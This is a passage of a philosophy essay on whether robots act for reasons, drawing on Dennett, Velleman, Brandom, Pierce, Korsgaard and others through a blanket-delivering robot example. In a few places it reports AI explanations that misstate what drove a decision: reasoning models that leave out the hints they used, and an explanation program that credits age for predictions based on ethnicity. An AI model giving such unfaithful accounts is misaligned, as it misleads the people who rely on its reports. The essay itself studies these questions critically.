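Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use human confabulation to argue that it would be a double standard to insist on seeing the inner workings of a machine. They consider tools that help to decide who gets a loan or bail. Critics complain that nobody can see how such a tool reaches its decisions, but Zerilli and colleagues reply that the same is true of loan officers. Officers may form an impression in the first few seconds from how well dressed an applicant is, and later give respectable financial reasons. People are often mistaken about their real motives, yet we usually accept a few sentences of reasons from them.

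Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to explanations, but they think machines should explain themselves at the same level people do, in terms that resemble beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving up for a house, we understand her decision without a catalog of her brain states. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, named this line of reasoning the equal-opacity argument.

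The argument concerns how much explanation we are entitled to, and a machine with no reasons could meet that standard. So even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that machines have reasons. Zerilli says in a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it tracks how the system behaves. SHRDLU's goal reports tracked its behavior well. The reasoning models that didn't mention their hints do worse by this standard, because a reader of their reasoning would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

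In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines but denies that we should therefore hold them to the same standard. He argues that the standard should depend on what the hidden processes are likely to do. Human processes evolved slowly, are much the same from person to person, and go wrong in familiar ways. AI processes vary with training and change quickly, so a plausible explanation could conceal something that no person would do. A nurse who misreports why she went to room 4 probably went for her phone or out of habit, whereas a robot that misreports its reason could have gone because of the color of the door. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

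This seems a good reason to hold the robot's explanation to a higher standard than the nurse's, whether or not the robot has reasons. Peters raises a different objection to the equal-opacity argument, that people who give a reason often make their later behavior fit it.

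## Explanations that bind the speaker

A nurse tells a visitor that she brought Mr Osei a blanket because he was cold. She may really have gone to his room for her phone. An hour later she passes another patient who is shivering. The visitor is still in the corridor and could ask why that patient has no blanket, so the nurse fetches one. Her explanation helped cause this second trip, even if it was false about the first.

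Peters uses this effect against the equal-opacity argument, and it also casts doubt on the skeptic's premise that narration only adds another output. Tests that overwrite a robot's trace show whether words affect the movement that immediately follows, but not whether giving an explanation affects what the speaker does later. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Velleman disagreed about a robot for which the second question matters a great deal.

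### The robot that called itself Gilbert

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, imagines a computer that writes novels. Its designers switch it on without having chosen a plot, and it prints "Call me Gilbert", followed by what seems to be Gilbert's autobiography. Dennett stipulates that the machine is not conscious and does not think. Gilbert is a fictional character, like Ishmael in *Moby-Dick*, but the machine that made him up has no self.

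Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a television camera. It still writes about Gilbert, but Gilbert's adventures now match the robot's own. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, someone soon hits Gilbert with a bat in the story. When the robot is stuck in a closet, it calls "Help me!", and whoever lets it out gets a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett thinks we can still maintain that the computer knows nothing about the world, and doesn't even know that it is creating a character.

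Dennett thinks human selves are like Gilbert. We make sense of what a person says and does by supposing that it all comes from a single self, much as physicists explain why a lamp doesn't tip over by citing its center of gravity. A center of gravity is useful in explanations, but it would be a mistake to look for it among the lamp's atoms, and Dennett thinks looking for the self in the brain is the same kind of mistake. He calls both fictions. In *Artifactual selves*, a later reply to a critic, Dennett (2016) adds that such a fiction is an abstraction, like the Equator or a dollar, rather than an illusion.

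If the blanket robot's "I" refers to a character like Gilbert, some questions about its reasons may have no answer. Conan Doyle never indicated whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder blade, so there is no fact about whether he had one. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the robot's character was concerned about Mr Osei or only wanted to finish its round. If a visitor asked, the robot could still answer, but it would be adding to the story, as the novelist John Updike would if fans asked about the early life of his character Rabbit Angstrom. Dennett thinks people do this too, and that their selves become more definite as they respond to the world.

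### Velleman's reply

In Dennett's story, the robot's life influences its novel, but not the reverse. Velleman replies in "The Self as Narrator", a 2005 essay reprinted in *Self to Self*, that a robot smart enough to write a thank-you note could also announce that it was going into the closet and ask people not to lock the door. It would then have to go there, or it might get stuck somewhere else while everyone searched the closet. So it needs a disposition to keep its story and its life in agreement, sometimes by changing the story to fit what has happened and sometimes by acting so that the story comes true.

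Velleman imagines several routines running at once and competing for control of the wheels. One directs the robot to the supply closet for new batteries, and another to the library for a book a professor requested. What he calls the narrative module writes the story and keeps track of all this. Its disposition to make the story true is too weak to override the other routines, but it can tip the balance between them.

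Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the battery routine pulls with a strength of 5 and the library routine with a strength of 4, and announcing a destination adds 2 to its side. If the robot says it is going to the library, the library wins by 6 to 5. If it says it is going to the closet, the closet wins by 7 to 4. Either statement would come true because the robot made it. But if the batteries are nearly flat and their routine pulls with a strength of 9, the robot will end up at the closet even if it has announced the library. With pulls of $b_1$ and $b_2$ and an added weight of $w$, the robot can choose either destination by announcing it only when

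$$|b_1 - b_2| < w$$

Velleman thinks people influence themselves in the same way. Someone puttering around the office at the end of the day says "I'm going home", and saying it prompts them to leave. Velleman calls it weakness of will when the words don't have this effect.

Velleman's experimental evidence is less convincing. He cites a 1987 study in which people who had predicted that they would vote later voted at a higher rate than average, apparently in part because of the prediction. But Smith, Gerber and Orlich did not find this effect when they tried to replicate it with a larger sample in 2003. The office example doesn't depend on that study, though, and neither does the robot, since Velleman only has to describe a machine that could exist.

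Velleman concludes that Gilbert is invented but real. Dennett thinks nothing inside the machine corresponds to the agent in the story, who is supposed to control what the machine does. In the revised robot, the narrative module does have that control, at least when the other routines are closely matched. If it writes "I'm hereby heading for the library", the sentence correctly describes its own effect. Velleman says of human beings, too, that "we really are the characters whom we invent".

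The skeptic's premise is false of Velleman's robot, whatever this shows about selves, because the robot's narration helps determine where it goes.

### Reasons, or one more goal?

Velleman also claims that the robot decides for reasons. Its narrative module chooses between the closet and the library by considering the robot's circumstances and active routines, then picking whatever would make the most sense as the next event in the story. If a robot has just reported that it is locked in a closet and getting frightened, breaking down the door would make sense, but backing up its hard disk would not. In Velleman's view, the considerations that make an action intelligible in this way are reasons for doing it.

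A skeptic could reply that Velleman has only given the robot another goal. Besides fetching books and batteries, it now tries to keep its story coherent, and "to keep my story coherent" reports a goal, just as SHRDLU's explanations do.

However, coherence plays a different part in the robot's decisions from its other goals. The robot goes to the library because a professor has asked for a book. Its concern for coherence explains why the request makes a difference to it, but the consideration it acts on is the request. Similarly, a nurse may want to act sensibly, but she wouldn't give that as her reason for fetching a blanket. To pursue coherence, the robot must also take its other goals and its situation into account, which a robot that only delivers blankets never has to do.

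It is harder to say what coherence is. Velleman can't say that an action makes sense when there is a good reason for it, because he uses coherence to explain what reasons are. He avoids this circularity by appealing to causes, so an action makes sense if one of the robot's active routines would satisfactorily explain it.

But a bad routine can make a bad action coherent. Suppose a programming error has given the blanket robot a strong routine of taking blankets away from cold patients. "I'm taking his blanket away" might then be the most intelligible way to continue the story. On Velleman's account, the robot would have a reason to take Mr Osei's blanket, even though his being cold doesn't count in favor of taking it.

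Velleman's *Self to Self* discusses a human case with the same difficulty. In 1945, the psychologist Prescott Lecky described intelligent students who remain poor spellers despite years of tutoring. He thought such a student had once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller, and now misspelled words to stay consistent with it. Lecky believed the same motive keeps an honest person from stealing. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated this but hopes he was partly right. If he was, the desire for a coherent story can preserve a harmful story as well as a good one. The student's view of himself helps to explain his mistakes, but it isn't a good reason to make them.

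Some philosophers would also object that Velleman's robot attends to its own character when it should be attending to the patient. A nurse who acts because Mr Osei is cold is thinking about him. The robot can include his being cold in its story too, but there the fact matters because it helps to make sense of the robot. So Velleman describes a machine whose words guide it, and which has motivating reasons if his theory is correct, but he doesn't show that it grasps what favors its goals.

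### Living up to a stated reason

Peters describes a similar loop in people, but emphasizes how others help maintain it. When people ascribe a reason to themselves, doing so leads them to think and act in ways that fit it, an effect called mindshaping. Suppose a recruiter says that she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, and then hires someone with even less. Her colleagues will probably accuse her of inconsistency rather than conclude that experience matters to her only on some days. People learn to expect such criticism, so once they have given a reason, they tend to act on it the next time.

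Peters supports this with follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments, which show that people can invent a reason and then start to act on it. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, those who had defended a swapped photograph tended to pick the face in it. In another study, participants were misled about how they had rated a policy statement. Many then defended the view opposite to their original one, and the change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

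The AI systems that Peters has in mind can't adjust their decisions to fit their explanations. They consist of one program that makes decisions and another that works out plausible explanations for them. Suppose the first predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and relies on their ethnicity, while the second attributes its predictions to their age. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation will often predict the decisions correctly, which makes the error hard to notice. The error will remain until a programmer corrects it. A judge who wrongly cited age, by contrast, would tend to start taking age into account.

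Peters thinks engineers don't let the second program control the first because forcing the complicated program to follow a simple explanation would make it less accurate, and they use it for its accuracy. If the simple explanation were good enough to make the decisions, they wouldn't need the complicated program. Peters also warns that people trust a stated reason partly because they expect the speaker to live up to it. A machine that gives reasons in the same way may win their trust without being able to live up to those reasons.

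Peters claims only that human explanations are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, but part of the evidence is weak. Peters infers that people usually live up to their stated reasons because accusations of inconsistency are fairly rare. Those accusations might also be rare because nobody checks. The recruiter's colleagues see only a few of her decisions, and "lack of experience" is vague enough to fit many of them.

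Mindshaping also comes too late to make the original explanation true. If the recruiter rejected the first applicant out of prejudice, applying the experience rule fairly from then on won't change why she did it. It may even make the prejudice harder to discover, because her later decisions will all support her story.

Peters's point about machines applies only to robots whose explanations come from a separate program with no influence on the decision. In many talking robots, the same network produces both the words and the movements, and engineers can strengthen the connection between them.

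### Choosing movements that match the plan

A robot arm can write that it will pick up the soup but then grasp the cream cheese instead. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this kind of failure without retraining the robot's model. On familiar tasks, a model they had trained on their smallest dataset always wrote correct plans, and most of its failures came from the movements.

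Their method works as follows.

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements for that step, where it would normally generate one.
3. A simulator plays out each sequence up to the point where the model would stop to write again.
4. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, compares an image from the start of the task with the predicted final image, and judges whether the outcome fulfills the written step.
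5. The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

With this method, the arm succeeded in 94 to 97 percent of attempts at familiar tasks, and in more than 91 percent when the researchers reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. On new combinations of skills it had already learned, it did up to 15 percent better than the other methods tested. It did worst when the background and the camera's viewpoint changed. Its success rate then fell to 45 percent, which was still more than 17 percent better than the next-best method.

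All of these tests took place in simulation, with 50 attempts at each task. Simulation gave the method a considerable advantage, because outcomes were predicted with a copy of the simulator in which the robot acted. A real robot would have to rely on a learned model of the world or a digital replica of its surroundings, and either could be wrong.

A simple calculation shows what this kind of selection can and can't do. Suppose each candidate has a 40 percent chance of matching the plan, the candidates are independent, and the checker makes no mistakes. The chance that at least one of the ten matches is

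$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.99$$

If each candidate has only a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. So the method can make a clumsy robot fairly dependable, but it can't do much for one that hardly ever produces the right movement. Wu and colleagues likewise say that performance depends on the quality of the model's proposals.

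The plan has real control over what this robot does. If the plan had named the butter, the checker should have approved a different sequence. This resembles Velleman's narrative module, which tips the balance between things his robot was already disposed to do. The plan's control is also the kind of feedback that Peters found missing from AI explanation systems, although here the words come before the movement.

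But the plan guides only one stretch of movement, whereas the recruiter also applies her stated reason to the next applicant. Suppose the blanket robot says on Monday that it serves the coldest patient first. To be bound by that statement, it would have to retrieve it on Tuesday and choose its deliveries accordingly. Engineers could build a robot that stores its explanations and checks new plans against them. So mindshaping seems possible for machines, but the method in *Do What You Say* doesn't provide it.

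The written steps are also only goals, such as "pick up the soup", and the checker considers nothing except whether the movements achieve them.

### What a speaker takes on

Doing what one said one would do is different from being committed to it. Someone who promises to return a book but doesn't is still obliged to return it. A railroad signal may match the position of the switch for thirty years, but it hasn't promised anything. So a robot could always do what it said without having committed itself to anything, and a robot that had committed itself could still fail to do what it said.

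The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars drew attention to this kind of commitment in his 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. He argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing the state they are in within what he called the space of reasons, not just describing it. The space of reasons is a matter of "justifying and being able to justify what one says".

Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of language, most fully in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of one another's commitments. Someone who makes a claim allows others to use it as a premise, and must defend it if they challenge it. A speaker who can't defend the claim should withdraw it. The speaker is also committed to whatever follows from the claim, even if they haven't noticed it.

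Brandom contrasts this with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but a person who calls something red takes this to imply that it is colored and to rule out that it is green. The parrot makes no such connections, so Brandom denies that it has claimed anything.

On this view, someone who brings Mr Osei a blanket and explains it by saying "because Mr Osei is cold" is committed to the claims that he is cold and that his being cold supports bringing him a blanket. A visitor can challenge either claim.

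### "He has a fever; does that change things?"

Suppose the visitor asks the blanket robot, "He has a fever; does that change things?" This challenges the step from "Mr Osei is cold" to "he needs a blanket". It doesn't contradict the claim that he is cold, because people with a fever often feel cold and shiver. The table gives some possible responses.

| What the robot answers | What it does | Does it meet the challenge? |
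|---|---|---|
| "I am delivering a blanket." | Continues to room 4 | No. It repeats its goal and ignores the fever. |
| "You're right, he shouldn't have one." | Continues to room 4 | No. It withdraws its claim in words but acts as if it still held. |
| "You're right, he shouldn't have one." | Turns back, as it would have if the visitor had objected that it was Tuesday | No. It gives in to any objection, so the fever made no difference. |
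| "It might. I'll ask his nurse." | Waits, then follows the nurse's decision | Yes. It suspends its claim until someone better placed can settle the matter. |
| "No. His nurse knows about the fever and asked for a light blanket because he's shivering." | Continues to room 4 | Yes, if this is true and the robot would otherwise have stopped. |

The last response shows that the robot can meet the challenge without changing its plan. But a visitor who hears that answer once can't tell whether it does meet the challenge. To find out, someone would have to repeat the scene with a nurse who doesn't know about the fever and see whether the robot stops.

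A robot that accepts the objection also commits itself to applying it in similar cases. If a fever matters for Mr Osei, it should matter for Mrs Lind in room 6, so the robot should check whether she has a fever before bringing her a blanket, even if nobody raises the question again. If it doesn't check, the visitor can fairly accuse it of inconsistency, as the recruiter's colleagues did with the recruiter.

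A robot with a language model could easily produce any of the answers in the table, so what it does afterwards is better evidence. Engineers could also write a rule about fevers to handle this one challenge, but the rule wouldn't help if the visitor objected that the blanket was wool and Mr Osei was allergic to it, or that he had asked to be left alone. The allergy is a reason to fetch a different blanket, while his request is a reason to ask him or to wait. A robot that handled many unexpected objections like these would be keeping track of what supports its delivery and what counts against it, which Brandom's parrot can't do.

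### Can a machine be a participant?

Even a robot that handled every challenge well might not be committed to anything. For Brandom, a commitment is something that people in a shared practice hold one another to, and it isn't obvious that a robot can take part in that practice.

Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell use ideas from Sellars and Brandom to consider this question in *Aliens in the Space of Reasons?* (2021). They note that AI systems, such as recommendation systems, seem to make knowledge claims, which we then use as premises. Yet these systems don't fully follow the rules for making such claims, which people can find alienating. Heinrichs and Knell conclude that the systems are very sophisticated instruments, and that it is a mistake to think they have entered the space of reasons.

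A bedside thermometer is an instrument in this sense. A nurse can use its reading as a premise, but if a doctor doubts the reading, the nurse has to check it. A recommendation system from 2021 was in much the same position. The comparison fits less well for a robot that can explain why it is still bringing the blanket, admit that it overlooked something, or change its plan. Heinrichs and Knell could reply that the robot is just a better instrument and that a person still has to answer for its mistakes.

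Robert Sparrow and colleagues make that kind of responsibility central in *The Testimony Gap* (2025). Following Brandom, they treat an assertion as an action the speaker is responsible for. Most people who have thought about it believe that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. If so, Sparrow and colleagues argue, machines can't be responsible for what they claim either, and so can't vouch for it. A machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if some person accepts responsibility for it.

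Suppose the blanket robot tells the visitor that the nurse approved the blanket, but she didn't. If the nurse had said this herself, the visitor could blame her for lying or for being careless. When the robot says it, he has to find someone who is responsible for what it says. The hospital could accept that responsibility, as it does for the printed notices on its walls, but then the robot's explanations would commit the hospital rather than the robot.

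One reply is that people can rely on evidence that nobody vouches for. If the nurse finds an old thermometer in a drawer and it agrees with three others, she has good reason to believe its readings, even if she doesn't know who made it. A robot whose explanations had proved accurate in thousands of tests could give her the same kind of reason. This seems right, and it makes the claim that a person must always accept responsibility look too strong. But it supports trusting the robot as we trust a thermometer, so it doesn't show that the robot can vouch for anything.

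Another reply is that answering for a claim may require less than full moral responsibility. Adults ask a four-year-old to defend what she says or take it back long before they hold her as morally responsible as an adult. A robot that defends and withdraws its claims might be responsible in this limited way.

The child, however, has something at stake, because she minds when people stop believing her. A hospital could respond to false explanations by no longer letting the robot make deliveries unsupervised, but the robot may not mind. If the point of holding speakers responsible is to make them more accurate, this might not matter, because the hospital can restrict or retrain the robot until its explanations improve. But if a speaker has to put something of their own at risk, retraining won't be enough. Brandom's description of the game doesn't clearly settle which view is right.

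A machine might act for reasons even if no machine can vouch for what it says. A nurse who has lied so often that nobody accepts her word can still fetch a blanket because a patient is cold. Brandom could reply that she learned to have reasons by taking part in conversations where people asked for them, and that she could still take part if others let her. Theories of action differ on whether that history is essential to having reasons or is only how humans happen to acquire them.

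## Why pursue the goal at all?

A blanket robot that could answer every objection about fevers and wool might still be unable to say why anyone should want Mr Osei to be warm. According to the skeptic's fourth premise, a robot has a reason for pursuing its goal only if it grasps what favors that goal. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true and what counts as grasping what favors a goal. Much of the disagreement is about which answer can properly be the last when a visitor keeps asking why.

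### A saucer of mud

In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who moves his arm up and down to pump contaminated water. He is pumping to fill the water tank of a house, and he is filling the tank to poison the people who live there. As with SHRDLU, each answer to "why?" names a wider goal that the previous step served.

Anscombe thought that a series like this has to end in what she called a desirability characterization, an answer that shows what the person sees as good about the thing he wants. Suppose someone says he wants a saucer of mud, not for any purpose, but just because he wants it. We would probably try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he enjoys the feel of it, or he has never had anything to call his own. If he denies all of this, it becomes hard to understand what he means by saying he wants it. But if he says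 that the mud is pleasant to touch, it makes no sense to ask what he wants the pleasure for.

This is a low standard in some ways. People can do small things, such as drumming their fingers, for no particular reason. And what someone sees as good in their goal doesn't have to be good. Anscombe allows that a Nazi who says an atrocity befits a Nazi has given the right kind of answer. His answer makes his action intelligible without justifying it.

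If the visitor asks why it matters that Mr Osei is cold, the blanket robot could say that being cold is miserable. That is a good last answer, and any robot with a language model could give it. But Anscombe requires a person to *see* what they want as good in some way, and saying so is only a sign of that. She would probably have ruled the robot out before this question came up, because she assumed that only creatures with sensation can try to get anything.

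### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a man who has a goal without seeing anything good in it. Whenever he sees that a radio is off, he tries to turn it on, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn was arguing against the theory that desires are just dispositions to act and that they give people reasons. He thought the man's disposition would explain why he turned on a radio but gave him no reason to do so, even if the radio was within easy reach.

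Engineers could build a robot like this man, using a camera, an arm and a program that recognizes when a radio is off. They could program it to say "because it was off" each time it turned one on. This answer cites a fact instead of a goal, and the fact does control the arm, since the robot would leave the radio alone if someone else turned it on first. With better planning software, the robot could also plug the radio in or move a chair out of the way, and explain that it moved the chair "to reach the switch". It could then explain how its actions help turn radios on, but it still couldn't explain why radios should be on.

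Now suppose the engineers replace the part that recognizes silent radios with one that recognizes cold patients, and have the robot fetch a blanket instead of pressing a switch. It says "because he was cold". The new robot is much more useful, and there is now a good reason for what it does, because being cold is bad for a patient, which can't be said of a radio that is off. But the program is otherwise the same, so the robot understands no better than before what counts in favor of its goal. We find its answer more satisfying because we can add for ourselves that being cold is bad for the patient.

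Someone who thinks desires are dispositions could object that Quinn's man is too simple to have a real desire. People who want something also notice opportunities for it, look forward to it and are disappointed when they miss it. Perhaps the man has no reason because he lacks these features, and not because he sees no good in radios being on. But if the features are only more dispositions, it isn't clear why many of them should give him a reason when one did not. If they include enjoyment, they involve feeling, which some philosophers think is what is missing.

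### Pierce's regress of whys

Bryony Pierce argues in *How Are Robots' Reasons for Action Grounded?* (2018) that the reasons of a robot without consciousness depend on what other beings feel.

1. Someone who acts for a reason must be able to justify that reason to themselves.
2. If the only way to justify a reason is to infer it from another reason, the whys go on forever.
3. Only the felt quality of an emotion or sensation can stop them, because it justifies a reason immediately, without any inference.
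4. A robot without consciousness feels nothing.
5. So its reasons can rest only on the feelings of its programmers or users.

This isn't quite the skeptic's conclusion. Pierce allows that the blanket robot can have reasons, but they are borrowed.

In an interview with Marshall in *panabstractism crashes xphi maybe*, Pierce connected this argument to a view of what consciousness is for. A body's needs keep changing, and so do the opportunities to satisfy them. Feelings track the needs and reasoning tracks the opportunities. Pierce thinks consciousness lets the two be compared on a common scale.

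She cited experiments on rats by the psychologists Tony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. The rats drank an unfamiliar sugar solution, and a mild toxin then upset their stomachs. Afterwards they still pressed levers to get the solution, and stopped only once they had tasted it again and found it disgusting. Rats given an anti-nausea drug before this second taste avoided the solution less. But rats that had already learned to avoid it did so just as much when given the drug, even though the solution would no longer have made them feel so sick. This suggests that a rat has to find the solution disgusting before it values it less, but can then act on the new value without feeling anything at the time.

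Michel Cabanac found a similar change in people. They tasted 50 ml of a glucose solution every three minutes and rated how pleasant it was. Those who spat it out kept enjoying it, but those who swallowed it found it highly unpleasant once they had drunk a liter.

According to Pierce, Dickinson concluded that goal-directed action requires consciousness "or some functional equivalent". Pierce makes the stronger claim that it requires consciousness itself, but the rat experiments can't show this, because an unconscious machine could behave the same way. The blanket robot could store a value for taking a blanket to each patient, and update it only when a sensor measured how the patient was doing afterwards. If a blanket made a feverish patient hotter, the value would fall and the robot would stop bringing him blankets. Covering the sensor during that visit would weaken the change, as the drug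 did in the rats, but covering it later would make no difference.

### Objections to each step

A nurse who sees that Mr Osei is cold usually fetches a blanket without first justifying her reason to herself. Pierce can reply that she only has to be *able* to justify it. Even so, this justification step is about whether someone grasps a reason, not whether there is one.

Goals might support one another, so that the chain of reasons needs no final goal. A nurse wants her patients to be comfortable because it helps them recover, and she wants them to recover partly because illness is uncomfortable. Velleman's robot justifies its choices in much this way, though bad goals can also support one another.

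The regress also doesn't mean that a robot without feelings couldn't act. *The Motivational Regress*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the reasoning part of a human brain would stall if nothing seemed good or bad in itself. But the essay accepts that chess programs work differently, because they are driven entirely by an objective that somebody set in advance. A chess program keeps playing even though it has no answer to why it should win. At most, the regress shows that the program has no justification of its own for its moves.

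On one view, only feelings can put an end to asking why we should pursue a goal. Pierce told Marshall that how we feel about an expected outcome is "sufficient to convince us" that we have reason to pursue it. But a feeling can convince us without justifying what we do. An orderly who enjoys frightening patients may feel no need to ask himself why he does it, and his enjoyment doesn't seem to justify anything.

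Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, defend a view close to Pierce's. They argue that feelings of attraction and aversion give us reasons because of what they are like to experience, and that desires give us reasons only insofar as they dispose us to have such feelings. This explains why the man in Quinn's case has no reason to turn on radios. He is disposed to turn them on, but not to feel attracted to the idea. The view also seems to imply that the cruel orderly has some reason to frighten patients, even if much stronger reasons count against it. Some people will accept that implication, and others will take it to show that the view is wrong.

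It also matters what makes a feeling pleasant or unpleasant, a property psychologists call valence. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, thinks only two general accounts are available. On the first, valence is an intrinsic quality of experience, so a robot without experience couldn't have it. On the second, valence is a nonconceptual representation of value, so disgust would represent the sugar solution as bad, somewhat as sight represents a wall as white. Such a representation could be mistaken, and it isn't obvious that only a conscious being could have one.

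In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) tries to explain how value can emerge from how the brain processes information, starting from the body's need to keep its own condition stable. If that works, a machine might need a condition of its own to maintain before anything could be good or bad for it. *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* argues for something similar about desire. A lion hunts buffalo, and if it never eats the right food, it dies and stops hunting. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, an animal can have desires only because it has natural ends of this kind. The blanket robot has to keep its battery charged, but its deliveries don't help it do that. The nurse doesn't fetch Mr Osei a blanket to keep herself alive either, so the theory has to explain how desires that depend on natural ends can extend to things so far removed from them.

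A simpler objection is that Pierce looks for the feeling in the wrong person. At four in the morning the nurse may feel nothing as she gets the blanket. Pierce could say that the nurse, like the rats, is acting on a value that earlier feelings gave her. But the blanket is worth fetching mainly because of how Mr Osei feels. Perhaps the chain of whys does have to end in a feeling, and the feeling is his. In that case the nurse and the robot can differ only in whether they grasp why his feeling matters.

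**Robots without consciousness.** This step is close to true by definition, but it's unclear which robots it covers because there is no agreed test for consciousness. A robot that says it feels sorry for Mr Osei may have learned the phrase from people. Pierce also argues that it would be wrong to build conscious robots, because they would either be slaves or, if they developed values of their own, might threaten human life. That may be a good argument for not building them, but it doesn't show that they can't be built.

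**Borrowed reasons.** Suppose the programmer wrote the delivery software for the salary, and the nurse ordered the blanket to shorten her list of jobs. If the robot's reason depended on their feelings, it should have something to do with pay and lists, and "Because Mr Osei is cold" would be the wrong answer. Pierce could count patients among the users, which seems sensible, but that again makes Mr Osei's feelings the important ones.

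### Korsgaard on stepping back

Christine Korsgaard agrees that an impulse alone doesn't give someone a reason. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that the person must also endorse it on reflection. People can do this because they are aware of their impulses and can step back from one to ask whether to act on it. They reflect from the standpoint of what she calls a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a nurse or someone's friend. For someone who values being a nurse, a patient's being cold is a reason to act.

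The visitor could ask why she should value being a nurse. Korsgaard answers that human beings can't act without some identity of this kind, so anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing their own humanity. She thinks the chain can end there because nobody can reject this value and still have reasons to do anything.

On this account, "because Mr Osei is cold" gives the robot's reason only if the robot can step back from its goal and assess it. The robot would at least have to be able to find something wrong with a goal, so a module that printed "approved" after every plan wouldn't be enough. Finding something wrong may be difficult if the robot's designers have fixed the goal in advance. According to an abstract from a conference organized by PT-AI, the predominant view in the literature on AI's long-term risks is that an artificial agent can't rationally change its final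 goal. The abstract disputes this view on the grounds that it relies on questionable assumptions about how intelligent agents behave. Either way, Korsgaard's theory may not require an agent to be able to give up its goal. A nurse might be incapable of becoming indifferent to suffering and still ask herself whether it matters and conclude that it does.

People can reflect and still endorse something terrible, which is a difficulty for Korsgaard. In a reply in the same book, G. A. Cohen imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor and wholeheartedly endorses it. Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso does have obligations of a sort, but that if he reflected far enough, he would see that he had to give up the role. That answer depends on her argument about humanity, which many philosophers don't accept. Without that argument, a robot's goal might not be worth pursuing even if the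 robot endorsed it on reflection.

### Recognizing value without feeling it

Perhaps the chain can end in a truth, such as that Mr Osei's discomfort is bad for him. *Reasons and Practical Possibility* (Robertson 2019) explains that many philosophers think we can appreciate reasons through pure practical reasoning or normative insight, without relying on any motive we already have. On this view, feelings may help a nurse notice that discomfort matters, but someone could understand this without them, just as they could understand that a proof is valid.

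This is the most promising view for a robot that feels nothing. If the blanket robot recognized that Mr Osei's discomfort was bad and acted on that, "because he is cold" would state its own reason. But it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to recognize a value. Sorting situations into good and bad isn't enough, because the radio robot could label every radio that was off "bad". The robot would have to use its judgment that discomfort is bad as people do, for example by applying it to new kinds of discomfort and revising it when someone pointed out a mistake.

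Some evidence suggests that knowing about a harm isn't enough to make people avoid it. *The Motivational Regress* describes pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients can sense pain but find it much less unpleasant, or not unpleasant at all. They typically know that it ought to be unpleasant, yet they have little motivation to avoid it and usually need close supervision to keep them from injuring themselves. This supports Pierce's claim that feelings play a large part in human motivation. It is weaker evidence about robots, because engineers could connect a robot's judgments directly to its movements, with no unpleasant feeling in between.

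### The Humean reply

David Hume thought that if we keep asking why someone does something, we eventually reach a goal that has no further justification. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and when asked why, he says sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can't give a reason for hating pain and doesn't need one.

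Hume's own example ends in a feeling, so Pierce could use it. But many philosophers who call themselves Humeans think a basic desire is enough, whether or not it involves feeling. Robertson describes Bernard Williams's influential version, on which someone has a reason to do something only if it would serve a motive they already have. Williams uses "motive" broadly, for aims, interests and evaluative commitments as well as ordinary desires.

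A Humean could say that if keeping patients warm is one of the robot's basic desires, Mr Osei's being cold gives it a reason to bring a blanket. The robot wouldn't have to explain why patients should be warm, any more than Hume's man has to explain why he hates pain. That would make the skeptic's fourth premise false, at least for basic goals.

But then it seems that Quinn's man has a reason to turn on radios. Humeans can accept this and call it a very weak reason, or they can say that his state isn't really a desire, in which case they have to explain what it lacks. If they say it lacks feeling, they move towards Pierce's view, and if they say it lacks a judgment that something is good, they move towards Anscombe's.

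Humeans can also accept the skeptic's premise. Robertson points out that they can require a person who acts for a reason to grasp its significance, as long as this grasp depends on motives the person already has. A nurse would have to care about her patients to see their discomfort as a reason. If she did care, she could see it that way, and she would be responding to the patients and not just to an urge.

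Quinn's case makes it hard to believe that a goal by itself gives someone a reason to pursue it. So the skeptic seems right that having a reason requires some grasp of what favors the goal. But Pierce's argument doesn't show that this grasp has to be a feeling, and without that step, a robot's lack of feelings wouldn't settle whether it has reasons.

### Requests and orders

Even a robot without feelings eventually gives a last answer when a visitor keeps asking why. That answer is often that someone asked it to do the task. SHRDLU's last answer was of this kind, and the blanket robot might say "because the nurse asked me to".

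That answer explains why the robot has its goal, since the nurse's order put room 4 on its list. It may also give the nurse's reason, if she ordered the blanket because Mr Osei was cold. Whether it gives the robot a reason of its own is a separate question, and comparing the robot with a person following an order helps answer it.

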